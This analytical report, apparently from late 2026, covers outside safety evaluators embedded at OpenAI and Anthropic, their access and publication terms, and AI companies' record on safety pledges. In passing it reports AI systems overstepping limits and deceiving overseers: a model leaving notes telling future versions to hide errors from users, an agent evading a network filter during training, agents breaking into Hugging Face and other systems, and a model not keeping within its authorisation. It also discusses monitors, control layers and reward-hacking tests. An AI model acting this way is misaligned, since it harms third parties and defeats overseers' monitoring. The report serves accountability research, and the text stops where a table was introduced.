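OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro reported that California sued the company over safety in the same week, and that OpenAI said the assessments would also support its commitments under the White House Accord. It is therefore hard to tell how much the programme came from OpenAI's own interest in finding faults and how much from outside pressure.

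Apollo's team will look for subversion, which here means a model covertly working against its developers' intentions. OpenAI's announcement, quoted by thezvi, sets out four claims for Apollo to assess:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and deliberate attacks don't bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally.
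- The reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable.

Apollo plans one report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims. For the first stage, OpenAI has promised records of how its developers intervened in training. This is a significant concession, because Apollo had argued for access to this kind of log earlier in the year. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo will also receive relevant code and datasets, as well as results from RL runs, including the models' reasoning and rewards. It can query checkpoints from the middle of training. The access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods.

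METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. OpenAI chose the run, but METR can set its own priorities within it. It can sample checkpoints, rollouts and the records of OpenAI's misalignment monitors, and run its own experiments to draw out bad behaviour. No published account of an earlier exercise describes outsiders examining a frontier training run in this way.

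METR will see only one run. Choosing the largest is reasonable, since a long run gives a model more opportunity to learn from a faulty grader, but a fault in a smaller run could still reach a product. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. The two have preliminarily agreed on a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring systems than the one in the summer, but they haven't settled its scope.

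Transluce will assess OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. This is useful because OpenAI keeps relying on those tests long after an outside evaluator leaves. If a test for reward hacking misses half of all cases, every later model that passes it will look safer than it is. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

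Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Its researchers will monitor training runs and help debug them. Their findings will be mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of them. This looks much like contract work to thezvi. Mother Jones considers Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four because they provide for "deep access" without defining it.

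The table compares the three arrangements with the clearest terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the job | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Training material | Roughly what Anthropic's risk staff can see, except model architecture | Code, data, RL results with rewards, checkpoints and intervention records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs |
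| Employees and messages | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Only employees whom OpenAI has approved, and no access to Slack, its internal messaging system | Only researchers whom OpenAI has approved, and no access to Slack |
| What the lab can keep out of a report | Material in narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential material, including evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models |
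| What the evaluator can say about limits | That a redaction is excessive, without revealing what it covers | How redactions and refused attestations affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions |

### From discovery to publication

These terms affect the same finding differently. Suppose an engineer tells an evaluator that a monitor kept flagging a model during training for hiding its mistakes, and that the developers adjusted the training until the flags stopped. The example is invented but plausible, since UA.News reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, leaving instructions advising future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

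At Anthropic, METR's team could search the company's internal systems for evidence, question engineers and write up what it found. Anthropic could require METR to remove passages in the agreed categories, but it couldn't veto the findings themselves, because METR is free to publish its conclusions about risks, incidents and the company's practices. This is a clear improvement on March 2026, when Anthropic could have vetoed METR's whole review.

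Anthropic might cut the strongest evidence for METR's conclusion, though, because a convincing account of this fault would need to explain what the developers changed, and Anthropic regards details of its training as commercially sensitive. METR could tell readers that it considered the cuts excessive, which would at least warn them that something important was missing.

If SecureBio made an equally embarrassing discovery in its own field, it would need Anthropic's permission to publish anything about it.

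The route is longer for Apollo at OpenAI:

1. If the engineer isn't on OpenAI's approved list, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.
2. After the conversation, Apollo can't publish what it heard on the engineer's word alone. It must establish the fact independently, for instance from the intervention records, or ask OpenAI for an attestation.
3. If OpenAI declines and Apollo can't find other evidence, Apollo has to leave the fact out. It can tell readers that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.
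4. If Apollo does find evidence, it includes the fact in its draft, and OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material.
5. Apollo publishes its conclusion and explains how any redactions affect it.

The arrangement is weakest where Apollo needs independent evidence. OpenAI may withhold records if sharing them is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold them just because they are unfavourable, but Apollo may have no way to tell whether a stated security concern is real. A careful company could therefore follow every rule and still leave Apollo unable to confirm a rumour.

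Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found a fault in a released model, it would send OpenAI its report before publishing, and OpenAI could request redactions. Transluce could take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full, unredacted findings.

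The committee is a useful safeguard because its members can learn what the public can't. But the restriction covers the models that labs use internally before release, which are often their most capable. If Transluce found that such a model hid its mistakes, the board committee would know, but the legislators and customers who might pressure OpenAI would not.

### The dispute over "employee-like access"

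Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained of similar limits across the whole OpenAI programme. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she said that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She probably means Apollo and Transluce, since OpenAI's descriptions of both mention conversations with its researchers.

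Von Arx also objected that none of the assessors can read Slack. Engineers may express doubts there that they leave out of the formal log. Apollo will receive the log, so it can learn what the developers did, but perhaps not what they believed at the time or which warnings they ignored.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and request formal statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurances, said the company was giving "deep access" to the tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims.

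Ahmad's defence is partly convincing. METR doesn't need to read office conversations to find out that a grader rewards cheating, because the rollouts and scores should show it. For a narrow technical question, well-chosen records may be more useful than an employee's login. The lack of standards is a weaker defence. Altman had already set one when he promised employee-like access, and an employee can ask a colleague a question without first involving the company.

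Amodei wanted embedded evaluators to check whether labs follow their own safety practices and commitments. As thezvi observes, none of OpenAI's four assessments does this. Better access wouldn't change that, because the assessments have a different purpose. They examine whether models misbehave and whether OpenAI's tests and monitors would detect it. If OpenAI had skipped a safety step it had promised, its assessors might notice, but none of them has the job of looking for such omissions.

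#### Three dismissals

The critics included three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed. All three had been closely involved with the METR report on the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, they were ostensibly dismissed for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. He takes no position on whether OpenAI was justified.

The three researchers see the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge and argue that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, describes watching outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI for small improvements in access and scope in the week Balesni left the company. Balesni asked colleagues why these negotiations were happening when Altman had already promised continued, employee-like access, and says nobody had a good answer.

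The published terms support the dismissed employees' main complaint about access, regardless of who was right about the dismissals, though people who have just lost their jobs may judge their former employer harshly. Balesni's account also suggests that the limits were deliberate, since the evaluators had evidently asked for more access.

The dismissals may damage the assessments more than the formal restrictions do. An OpenAI engineer with a worry about a training run now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs after a dispute over sharing information with outsiders. If the engineer isn't on the approved list, Apollo also has to involve OpenAI before the conversation gets far. Some engineers would still come forward, but the number could be small even if OpenAI forbids no one to talk. thezvi makes a similar point about a chilling effect. Anthropic's instruction to share information with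 METR should have the opposite effect, if employees believe it.

### Accenture's stake in Anthropic

Anthropic's weak point is its choice of Accenture, a commercial partner. Only nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had announced a major expansion of their partnership. The two companies were forming an Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help businesses adopt Claude, about 30,000 Accenture staff were to be trained on it, and Anthropic became one of Accenture's select strategic partners.

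Anthropic has since set out four requirements for its evaluators: specialist expertise, access that extends to training and safeguards, freedom to publish, and independence. Clubic reports that independence means holding no shares in Anthropic and not depending on it financially or operationally. Accenture arguably falls short of this last requirement, because Anthropic pays it directly for its evaluation work and it also earns money by helping clients use Anthropic's product.

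The fees are probably the smaller problem. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year if it spreads the money evenly. Even if Anthropic paid its whole share to Accenture, that would be about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Accenture could afford to lose the contract, but its specialist unit, Faculty, might find that much harder because the contract could be a large part of its work.

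The commercial partnership creates a more awkward incentive, because it puts Accenture in much the same position as the travel agency in Tsoy's model. Accenture has good reason to find faults that would affect its clients and to press Anthropic to fix them. It has much less reason to publish them, because a damaging report would make Claude harder to sell. It also gains little by looking for dangers to people who aren't its clients.

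Anthropic chose Accenture mostly for its experience. Accenture helps companies and governments in many industries use AI, and Anthropic believes this knowledge will inform the evaluations. Accenture adds that Faculty has tested models for some leading AI labs and helped build the British health service's early warning system during the COVID-19 pandemic. Faculty's testing record is relevant. Experience of deploying AI in businesses should help with ordinary failures, such as a model misreading a company's instructions, but seems less useful for detecting a model that deliberately hides its aims.

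Anthropic describes direct payment as temporary. The Tribune reports that the company would like long-term funding to come from governments or pooled funds, as it proposed in its Advanced AI Framework in June. A pooled fund would help most if someone other than the lab also chose the evaluator. Otherwise Anthropic could still drop an evaluator that embarrassed it and ask the fund to pay for a friendlier one.

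For now, Anthropic gives its strongest publication rights to METR, which it doesn't pay. Its other partnerships, including the one with Faculty, are at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. This reduces the harm that Accenture's conflict of interest could do, because the public doesn't have to rely on Accenture alone. It would be more worrying if Anthropic later let METR's arrangement lapse and presented Accenture as a replacement.

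OpenAI may also have a conflict of interest with Goodfire. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned the idea down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but its investors might still hope for another offer, and a harsh public report about OpenAI could discourage one. The conflict matters more if OpenAI presents Goodfire's work as an independent check than if Goodfire is helping OpenAI's researchers debug their models.

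### METR's proposals and AVERI's levels

METR's October proposals are more specific than the promises were, so they test the contracts more strictly. Besides its requests about interviews and publication, METR argued that evaluators should ideally have about the same access to a lab's codebase and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions, including access to the training code and the company's simulation tools. The aim would be to understand the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents.

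Anthropic's terms for METR meet much of this. The METR team has roughly the same access as staff who do similar work, with model architecture as the main technical exception. Employees have permission to speak openly. METR can also disclose the limits on its work, and NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* quotes METR's promise to describe the scope, access and other limitations in its report.

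OpenAI does worst on private interviews. An interview isn't very private if the company chose the employee or must be involved before it can begin. OpenAI does better on openness about limits on access. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Readers will therefore see where the evaluator tried to look, not just that some material was redacted. They could learn a good deal about OpenAI from a long list of refused requests, even if Transluce found no fault in the company's tests.

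Timely publication is harder to judge because none of the reports are due yet. METR and Redwood finished their exercise at OpenAI in August, but the public didn't get a summary until October. After a similar delay in reporting on a test of a new model, the lab could already have moved on to the next one.

Another yardstick comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage leads. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance, ranging from audits of a system over a limited period to continuous verification that could withstand deception by the company.

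OpenAI's pilots are towards the lower end of that scale. They last for weeks or months, and the company selects the training run, the models, many of the documents and the employees. Such a pilot can reveal a fault that OpenAI overlooked, but it can't rule out one that OpenAI decided to hide, because the company could leave it outside the agreed scope.

METR's position at Anthropic is stronger because its team can move around the company's systems more freely and is more likely to notice a missing run or a document that contradicts an official answer. But six people with employee accounts can't guarantee that the company's records are complete. The Hugging Face investigators could check for completeness only because they had a second set of records. The highest level would probably require tamper-resistant logs and permanent access, and neither lab has promised both.

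### People and money

The teams are small for the questions they have to answer. Six Apollo researchers working full-time for four months would put in roughly 4,000 hours, or about 1,000 hours for each of four claims if divided evenly. That is far more than the 240 hours available in the sandbagging game, and Apollo will also have training records that the game's investigators lacked. But it will have to examine a far larger system and look for faults that nobody planted.

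Transluce has less time, only six weeks from early December to mid-January, including the Christmas holidays. This may be enough to judge whether a selected set of tests is well designed, but it is hardly enough to build better ones and try them on every model.

Transluce, like METR, accepts no payment for its assessment, though OpenAI will provide computing, equipment and workspace. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that have given METR free use of their models. With $71 million in commitments, METR could afford to refuse a bad offer, but it still depends on the labs for access. It worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on its published evaluations of their models, but tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download, without the companies' involvement.

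The planned investment by Anthropic and Accenture is much larger than METR's funds. Anthropic says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity for independent evaluation. Accenture describes the purpose more broadly as AI safety, so some of the money may pay for work that has little to do with inspecting Anthropic. Accenture also warns investors in its press release that such expectations are not promises. Still, if even a tenth of Anthropic's share went to independent evaluators, they would receive at least $100 million, more than METR recently raised.

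More money would not quickly produce more experienced evaluators. METR already has assignments at both labs and must keep its Anthropic team's work separate from other projects. Apollo and Transluce will be busy at OpenAI during the winter. Amodei proposed that every frontier developer admit embedded evaluators. Google and Meta have let METR examine their internal models, and xAI has given it access for testing, but those arrangements need far fewer people than a permanent team inside each company. If all of them asked for six evaluators of METR's standard at once, they would compete for the same few specialists, whom the labs also want to hire.

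OpenAI's pilots will also end soon after the evaluators have become familiar with the lab. Apollo has not said when its four months will start, but they would end in March 2027 if the team started as soon as OpenAI announced the agreement. Transluce expects to return in early 2027 for a deeper assessment, but the details have not been agreed. By then OpenAI will have seen the first findings and will know how much the next visit might embarrass it.

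## Whether companies have kept their public safety pledges

AI companies have been making public safety promises since 2023, so there is now a short record of whether they keep them. Altman promised employee-level access, but the contracts OpenAI signed two months later provided less.

Seven companies made the first large set of pledges in July 2023, when they gave the Biden White House eight commitments on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The signatories intended to follow the commitments until regulation covered the same issues. The Trump administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in 2025 but left the commitments in place.

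### Scoring the 2023 commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on them. They split the commitment on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) into three indicators: whether a company does it internally, whether it brings in outsiders, and whether the work covers every risk listed in the commitment. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on 75.6%, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

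The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple scored lowest, with 13.3%. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the original group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, part of their scores reflects what those companies would have done without the pledges.

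A company that scored zero may still have kept its commitment. The researchers counted only what companies had themselves published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence. A company that secured its models well but published nothing about it would score the same as one that did nothing. The method could also be too generous. Meta's partnerships with two child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

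Companies did worst on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The study's abstract gives an average score of 17% for this commitment, but its results table gives 23%. The figures differ because the text lists Palantir among 11 companies with no points, while the table gives it full marks. The average is 16.7% with Palantir at zero and 22.9% with Palantir at 100%, and weight security ranks last either way. Companies have some excuse for secrecy about security, but Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each published enough to earn two of the three points.

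The highest average was 92%, for watermarking and other ways of tracing AI-made content, but half the companies received the points even though they made no audio or image models.

Individual indicators reveal more about outside scrutiny. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which helps to sell the models. Only five had published safety evaluations, and there was evidence of external red-teaming at eight. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had shared non-public information with the government, through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. Companies acting purely in their own interest might well have produced similar results.

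### OpenAI's 20% of computing

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on aligning AI systems much more intelligent than people, and promised it 20% of the computing the company had secured to date, over the next four years. The promise was based only on computing OpenAI had secured by then, so its share of the total would shrink if the company acquired more. Suppose a lab had secured 100 units of computing and set aside 20. If it used 100 units in the first year and tripled its use each year, it would use 4,000 units over four years, and the 20 units would be 0.5% of that total.

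The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more and that the team's allocation never came close to 20%. OpenAI told Bloomberg it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its other research.

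OpenAI could argue that alignment work elsewhere in the company counts towards the 20%, and the pledge's four years don't end until July 2027. Outsiders can't verify whether OpenAI is keeping the pledge without an account of how it uses its computing power, but the reported evidence suggests that OpenAI dropped it.

### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Mistral, xAI and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set out what level of risk the company considered intolerable and how it would stay below that level. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits.

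Most of the leading labs kept their Seoul pledge to publish a safety framework. Before Seoul, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the leading developers had published one. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in February 2025, which suggests that the deadline had some effect. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covered twelve companies, ten of them original Seoul signatories. The other six original signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu, aren't on METR's list, but they may still have published frameworks.

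xAI was late. It published a draft for the Paris summit, but the draft applied only to future models that were not yet in development. The company promised a revised version within three months. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed when the deadline passed in May 2025 with nothing published, and TechCrunch reported it. The final framework appeared in August, about three months late. xAI does not appear to have explained the delay publicly.

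Whether Google kept its pledge depends on what counts as a release. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 without a safety report, then published a short model card in April and a longer technical report later. Google said that the March version was experimental, that it had tested the model for safety, and that documentation would come with general availability. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promises. The report was late if the March version counts as a release, but early if only general availability counts, since that came in June. The critics' reading fits the purpose of the pledge better, because the public could already use the model in March and was exposed to whatever risks it posed.

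OpenAI relied on a similar distinction in April 2025, when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the document in which a lab reports a model's safety tests. Its stated reason was that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model. Still, the leading US labs now routinely publish system cards for their main models, and some of the cards are hundreds of pages long. METR's criticism of Anthropic's staff survey depended on answers the company had published in these documents.

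### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, was first published in December 2023 and barred the release of any model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced this limit with a test of whether safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. It also added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

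Before using the clause, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. The justification is presumably that one company's caution achieves less once an equally dangerous model is on the market. Outsiders could at least notice if OpenAI used the clause openly. But the pledge is narrower than the original, because it now depends partly on what OpenAI's least careful competitor does and not only on OpenAI's own models.

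Anthropic's 2023 scaling policy committed the company to pause training or delay deployment whenever its models outgrew its ability to keep them safe. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that unconditional promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

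Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone, and that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic also argued that meeting its highest safety standards alone would be very hard, and that governments had not moved towards regulation as it had hoped.

Gan's race model gives this argument some support, since one lab's restraint achieves far less in it than a limit on every lab. But Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it made the promise and competition was already intense. By 2026 the company's models were more dangerous and more profitable, so a pause would have been much more expensive, and the pledge was close to being tested when Anthropic dropped it.

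The new policy did add duties that outsiders can check more easily. Anthropic must publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of planned safety work, and it accepted outside review of some reports. METR's and SecureBio's reviews follow from this approach. The new promise is still weaker, because Anthropic can publish a report describing a serious risk without having to stop. Some readers may nonetheless prefer a promise that Anthropic is likely to keep to one it would have broken.

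### Safeguards introduced on schedule

Labs have also honoured conditional promises. Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3, for models that could substantially help someone make biological or chemical weapons. In May 2025 the company applied them to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had this ability. As a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology in July 2025 and GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity in February 2026.

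Both companies applied safeguards without proof that their models were dangerous. This counts in their favour, because a company determined to avoid its obligations could have waited for that proof. The safeguards also had a commercial downside, since filters that block dangerous requests sometimes block harmless ones and annoy paying customers. However, neither company had to keep its model off the market.

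Anthropic kept its pledge to activate the ASL-3 safeguards, but first narrowed what they had to protect against. Ryan Greenblatt, who later helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, pointed out that the company had relaxed the security part of the standard about a week before applying it. The revised standard no longer required protection against theft by employees who already had access to systems that process model weights.

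### The pauses of 2026

The strongest evidence that labs will make large sacrifices for safety comes from the second half of 2026. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. On 18 August the company disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (RL) aimed at deployment. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

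A broader halt followed in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces it to an agent that evaded a network filter during training on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and, for its most capable models, paused all other training, evaluation and use that involved tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

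Other labs slowed down too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes halting outside cyber evaluations and pausing its riskier RL environments for several weeks. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns.

OpenAI's August pause is the one best explained by a prior pledge. Its 2025 framework called for halting development at the critical level until the company had specified adequate safeguards, and the 7 August announcement concerned that level. But OpenAI had learned on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, which also gave it a reason to pause. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* relays a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about model cybersecurity months before the attack,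 which is some evidence that the company's policies had not been enough by themselves.

The September pause followed incidents more directly. Anthropic's case is clearer still. It paused some work after its own models had broken into other organisations' systems, even though six months earlier it had withdrawn its unconditional pledge to pause, so a company evidently doesn't need a pledge in order to pause.

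Ordinary self-interest can also explain much of this. An agent that exceeds its authority is a defective product, and one that hacks a third party brings its developer legal trouble. OpenAI faced a class action over the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots in the prospectus for its planned share offering. These incentives would be much weaker for a hidden fault that had not yet caused an incident.

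Outsiders could see that GPT-6.1 Astra had not appeared in October, but they could not easily verify the reason or confirm that training had stopped. OpenAI promised to resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. This new pledge has no date, and OpenAI itself decides when it has been met.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, while these pauses were in the news, six companies made another joint promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the signatories were the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, although both companies had joined the 2023 commitments, which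 xAI had not.

The accord has four layers of control. Companies monitor their models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the reports. The monitoring must also ensure that models don't hack into systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that this requirement followed incidents disclosed by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, so incidents appear to have shaped the promises as well as the pauses.

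The outside auditor's job is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This is close to a compliance audit, since a company that intended to monitor only half of its agents could pass by doing so. The clause also covers controls used during training, which could let an auditor examine graders and rollouts, but a company could satisfy it by showing the auditor only its monitoring software. None of the four layers includes publishing the auditor's findings.

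Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm that helped design a company's controls could therefore go on to assess them. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules about who can do them, but nothing in the accord would stop a company from naming a business partner as its auditor, as Anthropic did when it chose Accenture for embedded evaluation.

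The accord has no legal force. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* finds no penalties, no agency to supervise compliance and no certification process. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Zuckerberg described it as a start. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which carries some antitrust risk. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits alleging that the companies coordinated to slow AI development. A cautious legal department might cite those suits as a reason to keep the discussions vague.

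#### Compliance so far

The original text contained no deadlines. Trump set up a task force in October to coordinate federal policy on AI, and it had formally adopted a charter by the middle of the month, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported. Its members met all six companies on 3 December, with SpaceX representing xAI, and agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the timetable:

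| Step | Date | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | Agreed |
| Announce a process for introducing internal controls | 31 December 2026 | Agreed |
| Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 | Committed |
| Hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | "Will aim to" |

None of these deadlines had passed when the White House announced them, so it was too early to call any company compliant or in breach. Anthropic and OpenAI had a head start because they had already brought in outside evaluators, but those contracts may not meet the auditor clause. For example, Apollo Research's four claims concern whether models subvert their developers, not whether all of OpenAI's controls work.

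The dates improve on the 2023 commitments. Wang and colleagues recommended that future pledges set precise goals, suit each company's role, and include evidence the public can check, such as a report six months after signing. The timetable partly meets the first recommendation but falls short on the other two, because Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, has the same four duties as OpenAI, and no company has to publish what its auditor examined. An announcement that all six had hired auditors by 31 December would therefore reveal very little about their safety.

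### Independent scorecards

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies on a wider range of practices for its *AI Safety Index*. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta, Zhipu (now called Z.ai) and DeepSeek received a D, and Alibaba a D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI more intelligent than people. The institute's campaigning may make the grades stricter, but that would not explain why some companies did better than others.

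*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by academic researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scores companies on what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. The researchers revised their indicators between the two editions, so the fall doesn't prove that companies became that much more secretive. Companies were especially reluctant to disclose their training data and computing, which are among the things outside evaluators most need to see.

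Both scorecards came out before Anthropic dropped its pause pledge and before the pauses of 2026. They also grade current practice, so a company can score well without having kept a particular promise, or improve its grade after breaking one.

### Which pledges lasted

The individual cases are a rough test of whether pledges last longer when they are specific, have deadlines, take few resources to carry out and are easy for outsiders to check.

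| Pledge | Cost of keeping it | Could outsiders check? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 20% of computing for alignment (2023) | High | No | Unverifiable, reportedly dropped |
| OpenAI: limits on releasing risky models (2023) | High | Partly | Narrowed in 2025 |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall behind (2023) | High | Partly | Dropped in 2026 |
| Anthropic: apply ASL-3 safeguards (2023) | Moderate | Partly | Kept in 2025, after narrowing the security standard |
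| Seoul: publish a safety framework (2024) | Low | Yes | Kept by most leading labs |
| xAI: finish its framework within three months (2025) | Low | Yes | Late |
| Google: report on Gemini 2.5 Pro (2024 pledge) | Low | Yes | Late or kept, depending on what counts as a release |

OpenAI did not keep its computing pledge, even though the pledge specified a percentage and a period. xAI missed its deadline, but having a set date let a small watchdog group notice within days, and xAI did eventually publish. Cost seems to matter more than specificity or a deadline. The companies weakened all three expensive pledges and eventually carried out the other four, at least on paper.

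If cost had no effect on which pledges companies weakened, the chance that the three weakened pledges would be the three expensive ones is 1 in 35, or about 3%. That figure depends on how one classifies the cases. If Anthropic's late change to the ASL-3 security standard counts as weakening, the chance rises to 4 in 35, or about 11%. The seven cases are well-known ones rather than a random sample, and it is easy to call a pledge expensive after seeing a company abandon it. Several of the cases come from the same companies, whose decisions probably influenced one another.

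The White House study has far more data and somewhat supports the same idea. All 16 companies signed similar commitments and reported their models' capabilities, which takes little effort and helps sales. Only five published safety evaluations, which might put customers off. But the study measured disclosure at only one point in time, so it can't show which commitments lasted.

Pledges that are easy to keep also tend to be easy for outsiders to check, since most of them require a company to publish something. These cases therefore don't show whether companies kept their pledges because doing so was easy or because the public was watching. A pledge that was hard to keep but easy to check would be more informative, such as a promise not to release a model until an outside evaluator had published its report. No frontier lab has made that promise, and the accord's deadlines won't provide a similar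 test because a company can hire an auditor and convene a board committee without delaying anything.

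## Laws that require audits and their enforcement so far

Illinois is the only US state that requires frontier developers to hire an outside auditor, and the requirement doesn't begin until 2028. California and New York make labs publish safety documents and report serious incidents, but neither requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Two newer California laws regulate auditors but don't require any lab to hire one. The European Union's AI Act doesn't require routine outside audits either, but it lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand documents from labs and inspect their models.

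The table compares these laws. "Operations" are the arithmetic steps a computer performs while training a model. Legislators use the number of operations as a rough measure of the model's size.

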